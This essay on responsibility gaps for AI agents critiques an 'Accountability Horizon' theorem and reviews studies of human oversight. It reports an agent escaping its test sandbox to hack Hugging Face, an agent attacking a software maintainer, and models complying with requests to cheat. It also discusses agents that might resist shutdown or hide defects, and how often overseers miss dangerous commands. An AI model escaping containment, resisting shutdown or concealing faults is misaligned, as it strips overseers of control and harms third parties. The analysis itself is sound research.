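Even when nobody ordered an agent's actions, there are sometimes many human decisions to examine when asking who was responsible. In July 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It took about 17,600 actions over several days, without a human directing each one. But as DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced hacking, had made it less likely to refuse, and had relied on a barrier that failed.

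Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that Königs has not taken autonomy seriously. If a machine truly makes its own decisions, nobody can foresee or limit them, and asking engineers to be more careful is pointless. But this is true only of a machine with something like free will, and Champagne accepts that the argument needs that kind of autonomy. The freight company could have limited its agent by giving it a list of approved carriers.

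The reply is harder to defend when deploying the agent was the right thing to do. Suppose that human buyers at a freight company ruin ten shipments in every 10,000 by choosing bad carriers. The company tests an agent thoroughly, restricts it to vetted firms, has a trained person check unusual bookings, and reduces the figure to two. If the agent handles 10,000 shipments a year and its failures are independent, there is about an 86 per cent chance that it will ruin at least one in the first year. Suppose it does, and a clinic loses its medicines.

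The company had control, since it could have kept its human buyers, and knowledge, since it expected a loss of this kind. But its decision to replace them was not wrong, because keeping them would have ruined about eight more shipments a year, and different clinics would then have had a stronger complaint. The company may still owe this clinic an explanation and perhaps money, but it would be strange to condemn it for making shipping safer. Nobody deserves blame for this harm, and the predictability that Matthias thought so important has little to do with why.

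### Are gaps harmless?

Königs's second reply is that responsibility gaps would be nothing to worry about even if they existed. If gaps arise only where everyone has been careful, people can still be blamed for carelessness and so still have an incentive to take care. This answers the usual fear that people who cannot be blamed will stop being careful.

In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's summary, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller add that such cases are familiar. Bridges sometimes collapse although the engineers took every reasonable precaution, and nobody proposes to stop building them. Simpson and Müller think society may accept a risky technology if it reduces the total risk and keeps the risk to each affected person as low as is feasible. The second requirement matters because a technology could save many lives while making a few people much worse off. The freight company's agent would fail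 this requirement if all its mistakes fell on small clinics in remote places.

Champagne's main objection is that a harmless responsibility gap is a contradiction, like a calamity that bothers nobody. This seems to draw too strong a conclusion from a choice of words. If "gap" means that something is missing that ought to be there, then a gap is bad by definition, but Königs can describe the same cases as harms without blame and ask again what is wrong with the lack of blame.

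Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise a better objection: even if everyone agrees that careful people are blameless, it is not yet clear what counts as careful. Engineers have worked out over a long time how to build bridges responsibly, and a court can consult that body of practice. Nothing comparable exists for AI purchasing agents. Until it does, a company can call almost any loss unavoidable, and outsiders will have trouble showing otherwise. This doesn't refute Königs, whose argument is about people who really were careful, but it suggests that many supposed responsibility gaps will be cases of carelessness that nobody has learned to recognise.

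Daniel Tigard denies that there is any responsibility gap, harmless or not. Tigard argues that responsibility takes several forms, and that when one does not apply, another usually does. A developer who deserves no punishment may still owe an explanation, and people may reasonably respond to the machine itself by correcting it. These points are true, but identifying someone who owes an explanation does not establish who is to blame.

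### Taking responsibility

When nobody is responsible for a harm, someone might still be able to take responsibility voluntarily. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could agree in advance to take the blame for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, proposes that people can make themselves answerable for a harm simply by saying so, even after it has happened, much as they can give permission by consenting. Kiener thinks people should accept this answerability rather than blame or punishment.

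This has some appeal. If a director of the careful freight company told the clinic "this is mine to answer for", the clinic would have someone to question and a promise to hold that person to, which a statement of regret alone would not provide.

People can decline a voluntary duty. The directors most willing to come forward are likely to be the conscientious ones, and the company that most needs such a director may not have one. A blank cheque is worse, because a company could pay someone junior or desperate to sign it. Condemning an innocent person is unfair even if that person agreed to take the blame. Kiener's version avoids this unfairness only because it leaves the gap in blame unfilled.

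Trystan Goetze thinks the professionals who build a system should take responsibility for its harms even when they are not at fault, because what the system does is an expression of their work and they are morally entangled with it. Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who blamelessly kills a child helps to show why. A driver who shrugged and said it was nobody's fault would be right about the fault, but people would think something was wrong with the driver. Most would expect the driver to feel differently from a bystander and to want to do something for the family.

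Entanglement seems real, but it is hard to say where it stops. Thousands of people may have worked on a popular model, and it may power thousands of products that none of them has heard of. If all these people are entangled with every bad booking, it is not obvious what any one of them should do. The idea works best for a small team that built one agent for one purpose.

### Blaming the company

When many people contribute to an action, the organisation itself is a more promising candidate for responsibility. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be responsible in its own right if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand what is at stake, and controls what it does. Many companies meet these conditions. They have procedures for forming views and acting on them, and those views can differ from their members' views.

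Suppose the freight company has three directors, and its rule is to launch an agent only if it is well tested and the savings justify the remaining risk.

| | Is it well tested? | Do the savings justify the risk? | Should we launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two reasons separately and follows its rule, the company launches the agent, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. If the launch turns out to be reckless, it would be odd to put all the blame on Director A, and the other two can say that they never favoured it. But the company considered the matter and made the decision, and it could have used a better procedure.

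A company can admit a mistake, compensate people and change how it works, which is most of what people want from blaming someone. The old objection to blaming companies is that they cannot feel guilty, and that a fine falls on shareholders, staff and customers, most of whom had no part in the decision. These are reasons to be careful about punishing companies, but they don't show that companies can't be at fault.

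A bigger limitation is that companies can be careful too. The company that cut its ruined shipments from ten to two is no more to blame than its individual directors are. Blaming organisations helps when many people share the fault, but it doesn't help in cases where nobody is at fault.

### Blaming the agent

The agent chose the carrier, so one might ask why it shouldn't take the blame. It seems to have caused the loss as directly as a human buyer would have. People even talk to agents as if the agents were to blame, and the agents apologise.

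The law is different, at least in criminal cases, which normally require a guilty mind. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered royal grounds with a crossbow in 2021 intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail had told a chatbot companion about the plan, and it had replied that this was "very wise". Krook thinks a human friend who said such things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The chatbot was not guilty, because the law treats it as software without a mind.

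Sparrow argues that, whatever the law says, blaming a machine makes sense only if punishing it does. An army could lock up a robot, withhold any wages it earned, or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move people to pity it, or to feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that met this test would be a moral person, so there would be much less reason to send it to war in place of human soldiers.

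One can doubt that blame requires suffering, but DeBardeleben offers a reason to think sanctions fail on AI agents that doesn't depend on what machines can feel. A human buyer tempted to hire a dubious carrier knows they could lose their job, which affects the choice before they make it. An agent has no career or reputation to protect. After a failure, engineers may retrain it, restrict its tools or shut it down. These steps may well make the next failure less likely, but they work as repairs do, by changing the machine. DeBardeleben calls the mismatch "accountability asymmetry", since the agent selects the action while the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it.

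An agent's ability to predict outcomes does not close this gap. It may correctly predict that a cheap carrier could bring complaints, and that the complaints would lead operators to replace the agent itself, without having a stake in either outcome. It is also unclear what a sanction would target. Thousands of copies of the same model may be running, and deleting the one that booked the carrier would leave the others unchanged.

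None of this shows that a machine could never be responsible. List has argued that an AI system might qualify, for much the same reasons that a company does, if its builders made it able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. (Giving an agent legal status and money to pay claims is a separate proposal, and would not make it deserve blame.) But trying to make agents responsible by giving them something to lose could be dangerous. DeBardeleben warns that an agent with a strong interest in its own survival might resist being shut down, or conceal its defects to keep its authority. The freight company's purchasing agent, for example, would have a reason to hide the spoiled medicines.

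## Has it been proved that accountability fails above some level of autonomy?

Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility gaps exist. In *The Accountability Horizon* (April 2026), Tibebu and Shemtaga tried to settle part of the dispute with a theorem about groups in which people and AI agents work together. They argue that if the agents are autonomous enough, no way of sharing out responsibility can meet four modest-looking conditions. They name Singapore's framework among those that assume human accountability is achievable but offer no test of when it is.

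The theorem's proof contains a serious mistake, and a repaired version would rule out only one way of dividing blame. If the theorem were true, IMDA's principle would fail for some systems no matter how well a company ran them.

### The four conditions

Tibebu and Shemtaga treat responsibility for an outcome as a quantity to divide among the parties, including the AI agents. If sᵢ is the share that party i receives, their conditions, or axioms, are:

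- Attributability: only parties who causally contributed get a share. If sᵢ > 0, then cᵢ > 0, where cᵢ is the difference that party i's action made to the chance of the outcome.
- Foreseeability: no share exceeds that party's ability to foresee the outcome. So sᵢ ≤ fᵢ, where fᵢ is the probability of the outcome given what party i did and knew at the time.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share is substantial. For some party, sᵢ ≥ t, where t is a minimum fixed in advance.
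- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

Non-vacuity means a company can't claim accountability by giving a hundred people one per cent of the responsibility each, and completeness means it must assign responsibility for the whole of a harm.

The problem comes from combining completeness with foreseeability. If the only three people involved each foresaw a 20 per cent chance of some harm, foreseeability lets them bear at most 60 per cent of the responsibility between them, but completeness requires all of it to be assigned.

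### Compound autonomy and feedback loops

The theorem depends on two measures of autonomy. An agent's executive autonomy is the probability that it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Its epistemic autonomy is the share of its beliefs that the supervisor cannot infer from their own beliefs. Formally, this is 1 − I/H, where H is the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs and I is the part of that uncertainty that knowing the supervisor's beliefs would remove. Compound autonomy is the product of the two measures, so an agent with executive autonomy of 0.875 and epistemic autonomy of 0.8 has a compound autonomy of 0.7.

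Executive autonomy differs somewhat from autonomy in IMDA's sense. An agent that pays suppliers overnight without supervision has an executive autonomy of zero if it makes only the payments its manager would have approved.

The theorem also requires a mixed feedback loop, which is a chain of influence that includes at least one human and one AI agent and ends where it started. In one of Tibebu and Shemtaga's invented examples, a diagnostic model's output goes to a treatment model, which sends recommendations to a physician, whose updates go back to the diagnostic model. In another, officials review what several AI systems write, but nothing flows back to the systems during the same decision. This second example has no loop, and Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that responsibility in it can be fully divided at any level of autonomy.

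The spoiled shipment has no loop either, because nobody responded to the booking until it was too late. The theorem would be more likely to apply if the operations manager had rejected some bookings and the agent had adapted its next proposals. So the theorem doesn't cover the unsupervised agent but might cover a supervised one, which is odd for a result about losing accountability.

### Deriving the threshold

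Let A be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in a mixed loop, and let n be the number of members in the smallest such loop. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of that loop. By attributability, only those n parties can bear responsibility for them.
2. To foresee such an outcome, each member has to predict what the agents will do, and part of that is hidden. So no member's foresight exceeds 1 − A.
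3. By foreseeability, no member's share exceeds 1 − A either, and the shares total at most n(1 − A).
4. Completeness requires a total of 1. This is possible only if n(1 − A) ≥ 1, which means that A can be no higher than 1 − 1/n.

Tibebu and Shemtaga call this limit the Accountability Horizon. It is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.667 for a loop of three and 0.9 for a loop of ten. They illustrate it with an invented trading firm that has ten human staff, eight trading agents and a smallest mixed loop of three members. As they turn up the agents' autonomy, the shares shrink:

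| Lowest compound autonomy | Most that one member can bear | Most that all three can bear | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.621 | 0.379 | 1.137 | 0 |
| 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 0.784 | 0.216 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 0.940 | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.820 |

At 0.621 the three members can together bear more than 100 per cent of the accountability, so all of it can be assigned. At 0.700 they can bear at most 90 per cent, which leaves 10 per cent that nobody bears. That is still some way from accountability failing, since each member could bear 30 per cent. "Failing" is a much better description at 0.940, where nobody can bear more than 6 per cent.

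The argument doesn't need non-vacuity, which lowers the threshold only if the minimum share t is larger than 1/n. In a loop of ten with a minimum share of 0.2, for instance, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Otherwise, larger loops pass more easily because each new member adds another allowance of responsibility, though in practice it can be hard to get an answer out of a large organisation.

### The human share

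Some of these shares go to the AI agents, and an allocation can satisfy all four axioms even if the agents bear most of the responsibility. Such an allocation does not help a government that wants to hold humans accountable.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also derive a limit on the human share, though they emphasize it less. The h humans in a loop can together bear at most h(1 − A). With one human, this limit is below 1 whenever A is above zero. Suppose that only one member of the trading firm's loop is human. When A is 0.621, a level at which the system is supposedly safe, that person can bear at most 0.379, and the two agents have to bear the other 0.621.

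The medical example has a compound autonomy of only 0.175, far below the threshold, yet the physician can bear at most 0.825 of the responsibility. The physician's share may be much smaller, because the paper's recommended allocation is proportional to foresight. If all three members foresee the outcome equally well, the two models get two thirds of the responsibility. If the proof worked, this would be a bigger problem for Singapore than the Accountability Horizon, because it would affect nearly every system with one human overseer.

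### Where the proof goes wrong

The mistake is in the second step, which infers a limit on foresight from a limit on information. Suppose a manager and two agents book shipments together, and nine in ten of their shipments arrive late. The manager may have no idea what the agents will do today, but can still predict that today's shipment will be late, with a 90 per cent chance of being right. Yet if the agents are fully autonomous, the proof puts the manager's foresight at zero.

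The paper's appendix has a more sensible formula. To prove a related result, Tibebu and Shemtaga first bound foresight by the outcome's base rate (how often it happens anyway) plus a term that depends on information. With no information, this bound is 0.9. They then drop the base rate from the bound they use in the theorem, without explanation. If it is kept, the three members can bear up to 2.7 between them, and there is no shortage.

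Restricting the theorem to rare outcomes would not save it, because the shares of responsibility for a rare outcome can add up to less than the whole even without an AI. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping neighbour, who dies. He is the only person who acted, and he foresaw a one-in-six chance of killing someone. Under the foreseeability axiom he bears at most a sixth of the responsibility, and nobody bears the rest. This also refutes the claim that responsibility can always be fully divided when there is no loop. Most careless acts are unlikely to hurt anyone on a given occasion, so the axiom would excuse much ordinary carelessness.

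The axiom seems to confuse the probability that an act will cause harm with the probability that it did. Tibebu and Shemtaga base it partly on the legal idea that liability should scale with the probability that the defendant caused the harm. The chance of death was one in six beforehand, but once the neighbour is dead, the probability that the gunman caused it is 1. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, distinguishes these and suggests using the earlier probabilities when someone is deciding whether to act, and the later ones when judging what they have done.

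The axiom also counts only what people actually knew, so it would excuse the nurse who never reads labels, and a company could reduce its share of responsibility by not reading its agent's logs. Halpern notes that what people should have known may matter more in law.

The first step of the proof, which is meant to show that some outcomes depend only on members of the loop, also relies on a problematic assumption that nobody outside the loop can influence the members' behaviour. A director who sets the agent's budget can influence it, and so can the developer who trained the agent's model. In a densely connected trading firm, most of the staff probably can too. The deploying company, which is the main party that IMDA holds accountable, is missing from the proof's formal model because every party in it is either a human being or an AI agent.

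### Below the threshold

Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that a legitimate allocation always exists below the threshold. To construct one, they divide each party's foresight by the total for all parties. If two parties have foresight of 0.8 and 0.4, the total is 1.2, so their shares are two thirds and one third, which are both within the limits.

This works only when the total is at least 1. If the two parties have foresight of 0.2 and 0.1, the same method gives them the same shares, which are far above what they could foresee. The paper takes the total of at least 1 from the NESS test rather than deriving it from its model. Under this legal test, an act is a cause of a harm if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. But as Halpern describes it, the test determines whether something was a cause and doesn't assign amounts that could be added up.

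The simulations don't help either. Tibebu and Shemtaga generated 3,000 random systems and found unassigned responsibility in every one above the threshold and in none below it. But they calculated the unassigned part as 1 − n(1 − A), which is positive exactly when A is above the threshold, 1 − 1/n, so the results could hardly have been different. They say that the experiments check only the model's internal consistency, and that testing it on real systems would require measuring the autonomy of deployed agents.

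### What a sound theorem would show

Even if the proof were repaired, it would apply only to schemes that divide responsibility among individuals, limit each share by that individual's foresight, and require the shares to add up to exactly 1. That is one way to share blame for a fault, but many forms of accountability work differently.

Strict liability has no foreseeability limit, since a firm can owe the full cost of a harm it thought very unlikely. Under joint and several liability, a victim can claim the whole of an indivisible loss from any one of several wrongdoers. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine as evidence that the law leaves no part of a loss unassigned. They are right, but the whole loss is assigned by setting aside the foreseeability limit. A duty to explain isn't divisible, so if three people approved an agent, all three can owe a full explanation.

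Even blame need not add up to 1. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure a voter's responsibility for an election result by how many other votes would have to change before that voter's vote became decisive. If a candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to change, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1, for a total of 6. On this view, people do not divide a fixed amount of responsibility that might be too small to go around.

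Those who do want to allocate all the blame can use the Shapley value, a standard formula from game theory that divides a total according to what each member adds to the various groups they could belong to. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses it to divide a group's blame among its members. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) describes an alternative that tracks participation in a way the Shapley value does not, but allocates the full amount only in a weaker, average sense. Sharing blame therefore involves trade-offs, but they don't begin at a particular level of autonomy.

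### Ways out

Tibebu and Shemtaga offer several remedies. An organisation above the threshold can make its agents less autonomous, tie responsibility less closely to individual causes and foresight, or accept that some responsibility will go unassigned. If it needed to assign only 80 per cent, the threshold for a loop of three would rise from 0.667 to about 0.733, and the trading firm, at 0.700, would fall below it. They also suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions, perhaps using Shapley values, but leave the details to a later paper. They think the impossibility disappears in ethical traditions that treat responsibility as collective. A company that answers as a single body is a more familiar example of the same idea.

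They also claim that transparency and audits cannot solve the problem "at a fixed autonomy level". The qualification matters because, by their definitions, oversight that works well enough counts as a reduction in autonomy. If better logs help the supervisor predict the agent, its epistemic autonomy falls. For the agent that scores 0.875 and 0.8, reducing the second figure to 0.7 lowers its compound autonomy to about 0.61, which is below the threshold for a loop of three.

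Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim without the mathematics in *No One to Blame*. Drawing on earlier literature and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they list 20 conditions that they think can make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". But they too hold the arrangement of people, systems and institutions fixed, and accept that changing it may make accountability possible. They found 17 of these conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer who maintains open-source software after code it had submitted was rejected, and nobody could identify the agent's operator. Accountability failed in that case, but knowing the agent's compound autonomy would not have helped anyone find the operator.

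Robert Blanchette accepts the theorem as proven, reports reaching the result independently, and applies it to legal disputes over criminal risk scores, algorithmic discrimination and medical AI. Blanchette thinks courts keep having to decide such cases when nobody can establish causation. Even if so, this does little to confirm a threshold, because courts can lack evidence about causes at any level of autonomy.

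Naumov and Tao (2025) prove a more useful theorem in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*. They count a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, that person could have prevented it whatever the others did. Launching certain American nuclear missiles takes an order from the president and two officers turning their keys together. If the missiles launch, all three people are responsible, because any of them could have prevented it. If the president gives the order and the missiles don't launch, nobody is responsible, because neither officer alone could have guaranteed a launch.

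Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure for making yes-or-no decisions leaves no responsibility gap if and only if every possible course of events includes a moment when one person could have decided the outcome either way. This condition does not depend on how autonomous the agents are. If the aim is only to have someone responsible for each harm, it is enough that every path to harm includes a point where somebody could have vetoed it.

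The result becomes more complicated when people lack information. Someone who draws the short straw could have drawn the other one, but had no way to tell them apart. Naumov and Tao therefore require that a responsible person had a way to prevent the outcome and knew what that way was. By this standard, giving the operations manager a stop button would make the manager responsible for the spoiled medicines only if the manager could tell when to press it.

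## Can human overseers control agents well enough to answer for them?

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested whether overseers can tell when an agent needs to be stopped. They gave participants an agent's work, some of it faulty, and counted the faults the participants caught.

### What people approve

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission before running most commands. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

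Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

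Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with its own automated check, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Developers may well be more careful with their own files, but Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

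People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, analysed millions of interactions. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for the most experienced users. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This may be a better use of their attention, but there is no count of the problems they missed.

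### Reviewing finished work

An overseer who ignores an agent's individual steps can still check the result, but may miss defects in it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each did six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases, although they had been told that the tests covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

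Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although one group had only six people and the other seven. Experience with agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The samples are small, but if the pattern holds, people who oversee a good agent are more likely to miss hidden defects, because a good agent produces long runs of faultless work.

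Giving overseers more information does not necessarily help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use an agent that browses the web and lists its steps as it goes. Ten of the twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. One participant, who was ordering a pizza, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two new items.

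The researchers then built a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. People who missed an error with the new display were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the old display. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying that the agent's approach was reasonable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write of an "illusion of accountability", in which a company can have a full log and a person's approval for an action that nobody really checked.

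Some of the professional developers studied in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) likewise treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. But besides checking afterwards, they also restricted agents in advance, planned the work with them and watched them as they ran.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has worked well before. Researchers knew about it long before AI agents existed. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to deal with failures but takes away the practice they need to do so. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), their analysis showed that people are especially likely to skip independent checks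 when they already have a lot to think about.

Expertise reduces the bias but doesn't always remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

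Other studies find much less bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above a threshold, then saw an AI's estimate. They changed a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. This figure understates how persuasive bad advice was, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that found a strong effect used online workers with no stake in the result, which is also a reason to doubt that Anthropic's 13.6 per cent applies to professionals.

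Professionals doing familiar work can also fail as a safeguard. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals were as likely to follow the advice when the AI discriminated as when it was programmed to be fair, according to a summary by the EU Policy Lab (2025).

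In 2022 Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, drew on the older research to assess 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that people cannot do what the policies expect of them and, worse, that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to justify using faulty systems. IMDA's framework is less naive than those policies, since it warns about automation bias and tells companies to audit their overseers, but an audit can only show that oversight is failing.

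### How much one reviewer can stop

Suppose the freight company's agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. Reviewing them all would take about 16.7 hours, so the company has an overseer review only the riskiest 5 per cent, which takes 50 minutes. If those 100 actions include 80 per cent of the harmful ones, and the overseer catches 60 per cent of those, the review stops 48 per cent of all harmful actions.

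| What happens to the harmful actions | Share |
|---|---|
| The overseer reviews and stops them | 48% |
| The overseer reviews and approves them | 32% |
| The overseer never sees them | 20% |

All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate where effort is most useful. Reviewing every action would raise the share stopped only from 48 to 60 per cent and would take almost 16 more hours of work a day. In practice the share might not rise at all, because people who review thousands of actions get tired and bored. Choosing the right 5 per cent and helping the overseer concentrate on it takes much less work.

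A catch rate of 60 per cent may also be too high. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught 39 per cent of hidden defects and spent several minutes on each task. If the overseer did only as well as Anthropic's testers, the review would stop about 11 per cent of harmful actions.

Harmful actions are also rare, which makes it hard to stay alert. If two of the day's 2,000 actions are harmful, the 100 that the overseer reviews will include between one and two of them on average. A perfect overseer would approve at least 98 of the 100, so one who approved them all without reading them would be wrong at most twice. With the overseer in the example, about one harmful action a day would get through, and nearly four in ten of those would be actions the overseer never saw.

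### Vague goals and dishonesty

An overseer often gives the agent its goal as well as checking its work, and how people phrase a goal can affect how honestly it gets carried out. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to roll a die in private ten times and report the results. Each report earned as many US cents as the number reported, so lying paid. Some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. The share who were honest depended heavily on how they gave the machine its instructions:

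| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They gave the machine an explicit rule for each number | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine on | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, had almost the same results. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people wanting to profit from a lie without feeling like liars. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has plainly asked for a lie, but someone who turns a dial to "maximize profit" can leave the lie to the machine.

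When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked more of it from AI agents than from human ones. About half of the human agents refused when told to cheat as much as possible, even though they stood to earn money by obeying. The AI models overwhelmingly complied with the same request. Telling the models not to cheat at this task reduced cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The models tested included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are old by late 2026, and newer models may refuse more often.

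Lying about a die for a few cents is very different from running a freight company, but the instruction "cut shipping costs" is more like the dial than the explicit rules. A human buyer might have objected to trusting a stranger with medicines, and a company that replaces its buyers with agents loses those objections, perhaps without realising it had relied on them. A manager who keeps a goal vague to avoid knowing how the agent will meet it also deserves some blame for what the agent does, even if the manager sees none of it.

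### The moral crumple zone

If overseers often miss errors, a rule that holds them accountable may only supply someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may wrongly blame an accident on a human who had little control over the automated system involved. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

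The most famous test case for this idea is probably the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her as she walked a bicycle across a dark road. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her or determine that she was moving into the car's path. Uber had switched off the system's automatic emergency braking and relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. The car alerted Vasquez about 0.2 seconds before the impact, according to the timeline in *Blind Spot*.

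Nobody can do much in 0.2 seconds, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road, not to wait for an alert. Vasquez was looking down instead. Prosecutors said that Vasquez was streaming a television show on a phone. The defence said that the show was playing on a different phone, on the passenger seat, and that Vasquez was looking at a work messaging program.

Uber had made this kind of lapse more likely and more dangerous. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one, Fortune (2019) reports, and the unit that ran the tests had no formal safety plan. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the main cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road. It also listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective oversight of its drivers as contributing factors.

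Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges against Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. But they charged Vasquez, the driver, with negligent homicide in September 2020. Nearly three years later, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment. "The defendant had one job and one job only," a prosecutor told the court. The judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

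Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because a driver who had been watching the road would have had a real chance to brake. Vasquez deserved blame, but so did Uber, which made one person's attention the last protection against a system it knew was unfinished. Decades of research had already shown that people stop paying attention to machines that usually work. A clearer example would be an overseer who reads every request carefully but approves a harmful one because the agent's summary left out the crucial fact.

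### Designing better oversight

Companies can design oversight around these weaknesses, for example by asking people about fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject only 3 per cent of requests to run a command, but 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Many of the plan rejections may be about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. The operations manager would have found it easier to judge a plan to "replace our carrier with a cheaper one we have not vetted" than one more payment request among hundreds.

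Well-placed warnings also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six invented cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which contained serious errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how three other AI models rated each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the doctors without these aids, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

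Automated checks may make a bigger difference, because they are not affected by boredom. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a separate AI classifier reviews risky actions before they happen and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. The human testers caught only six that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have raised the figure to just under 90 per cent.

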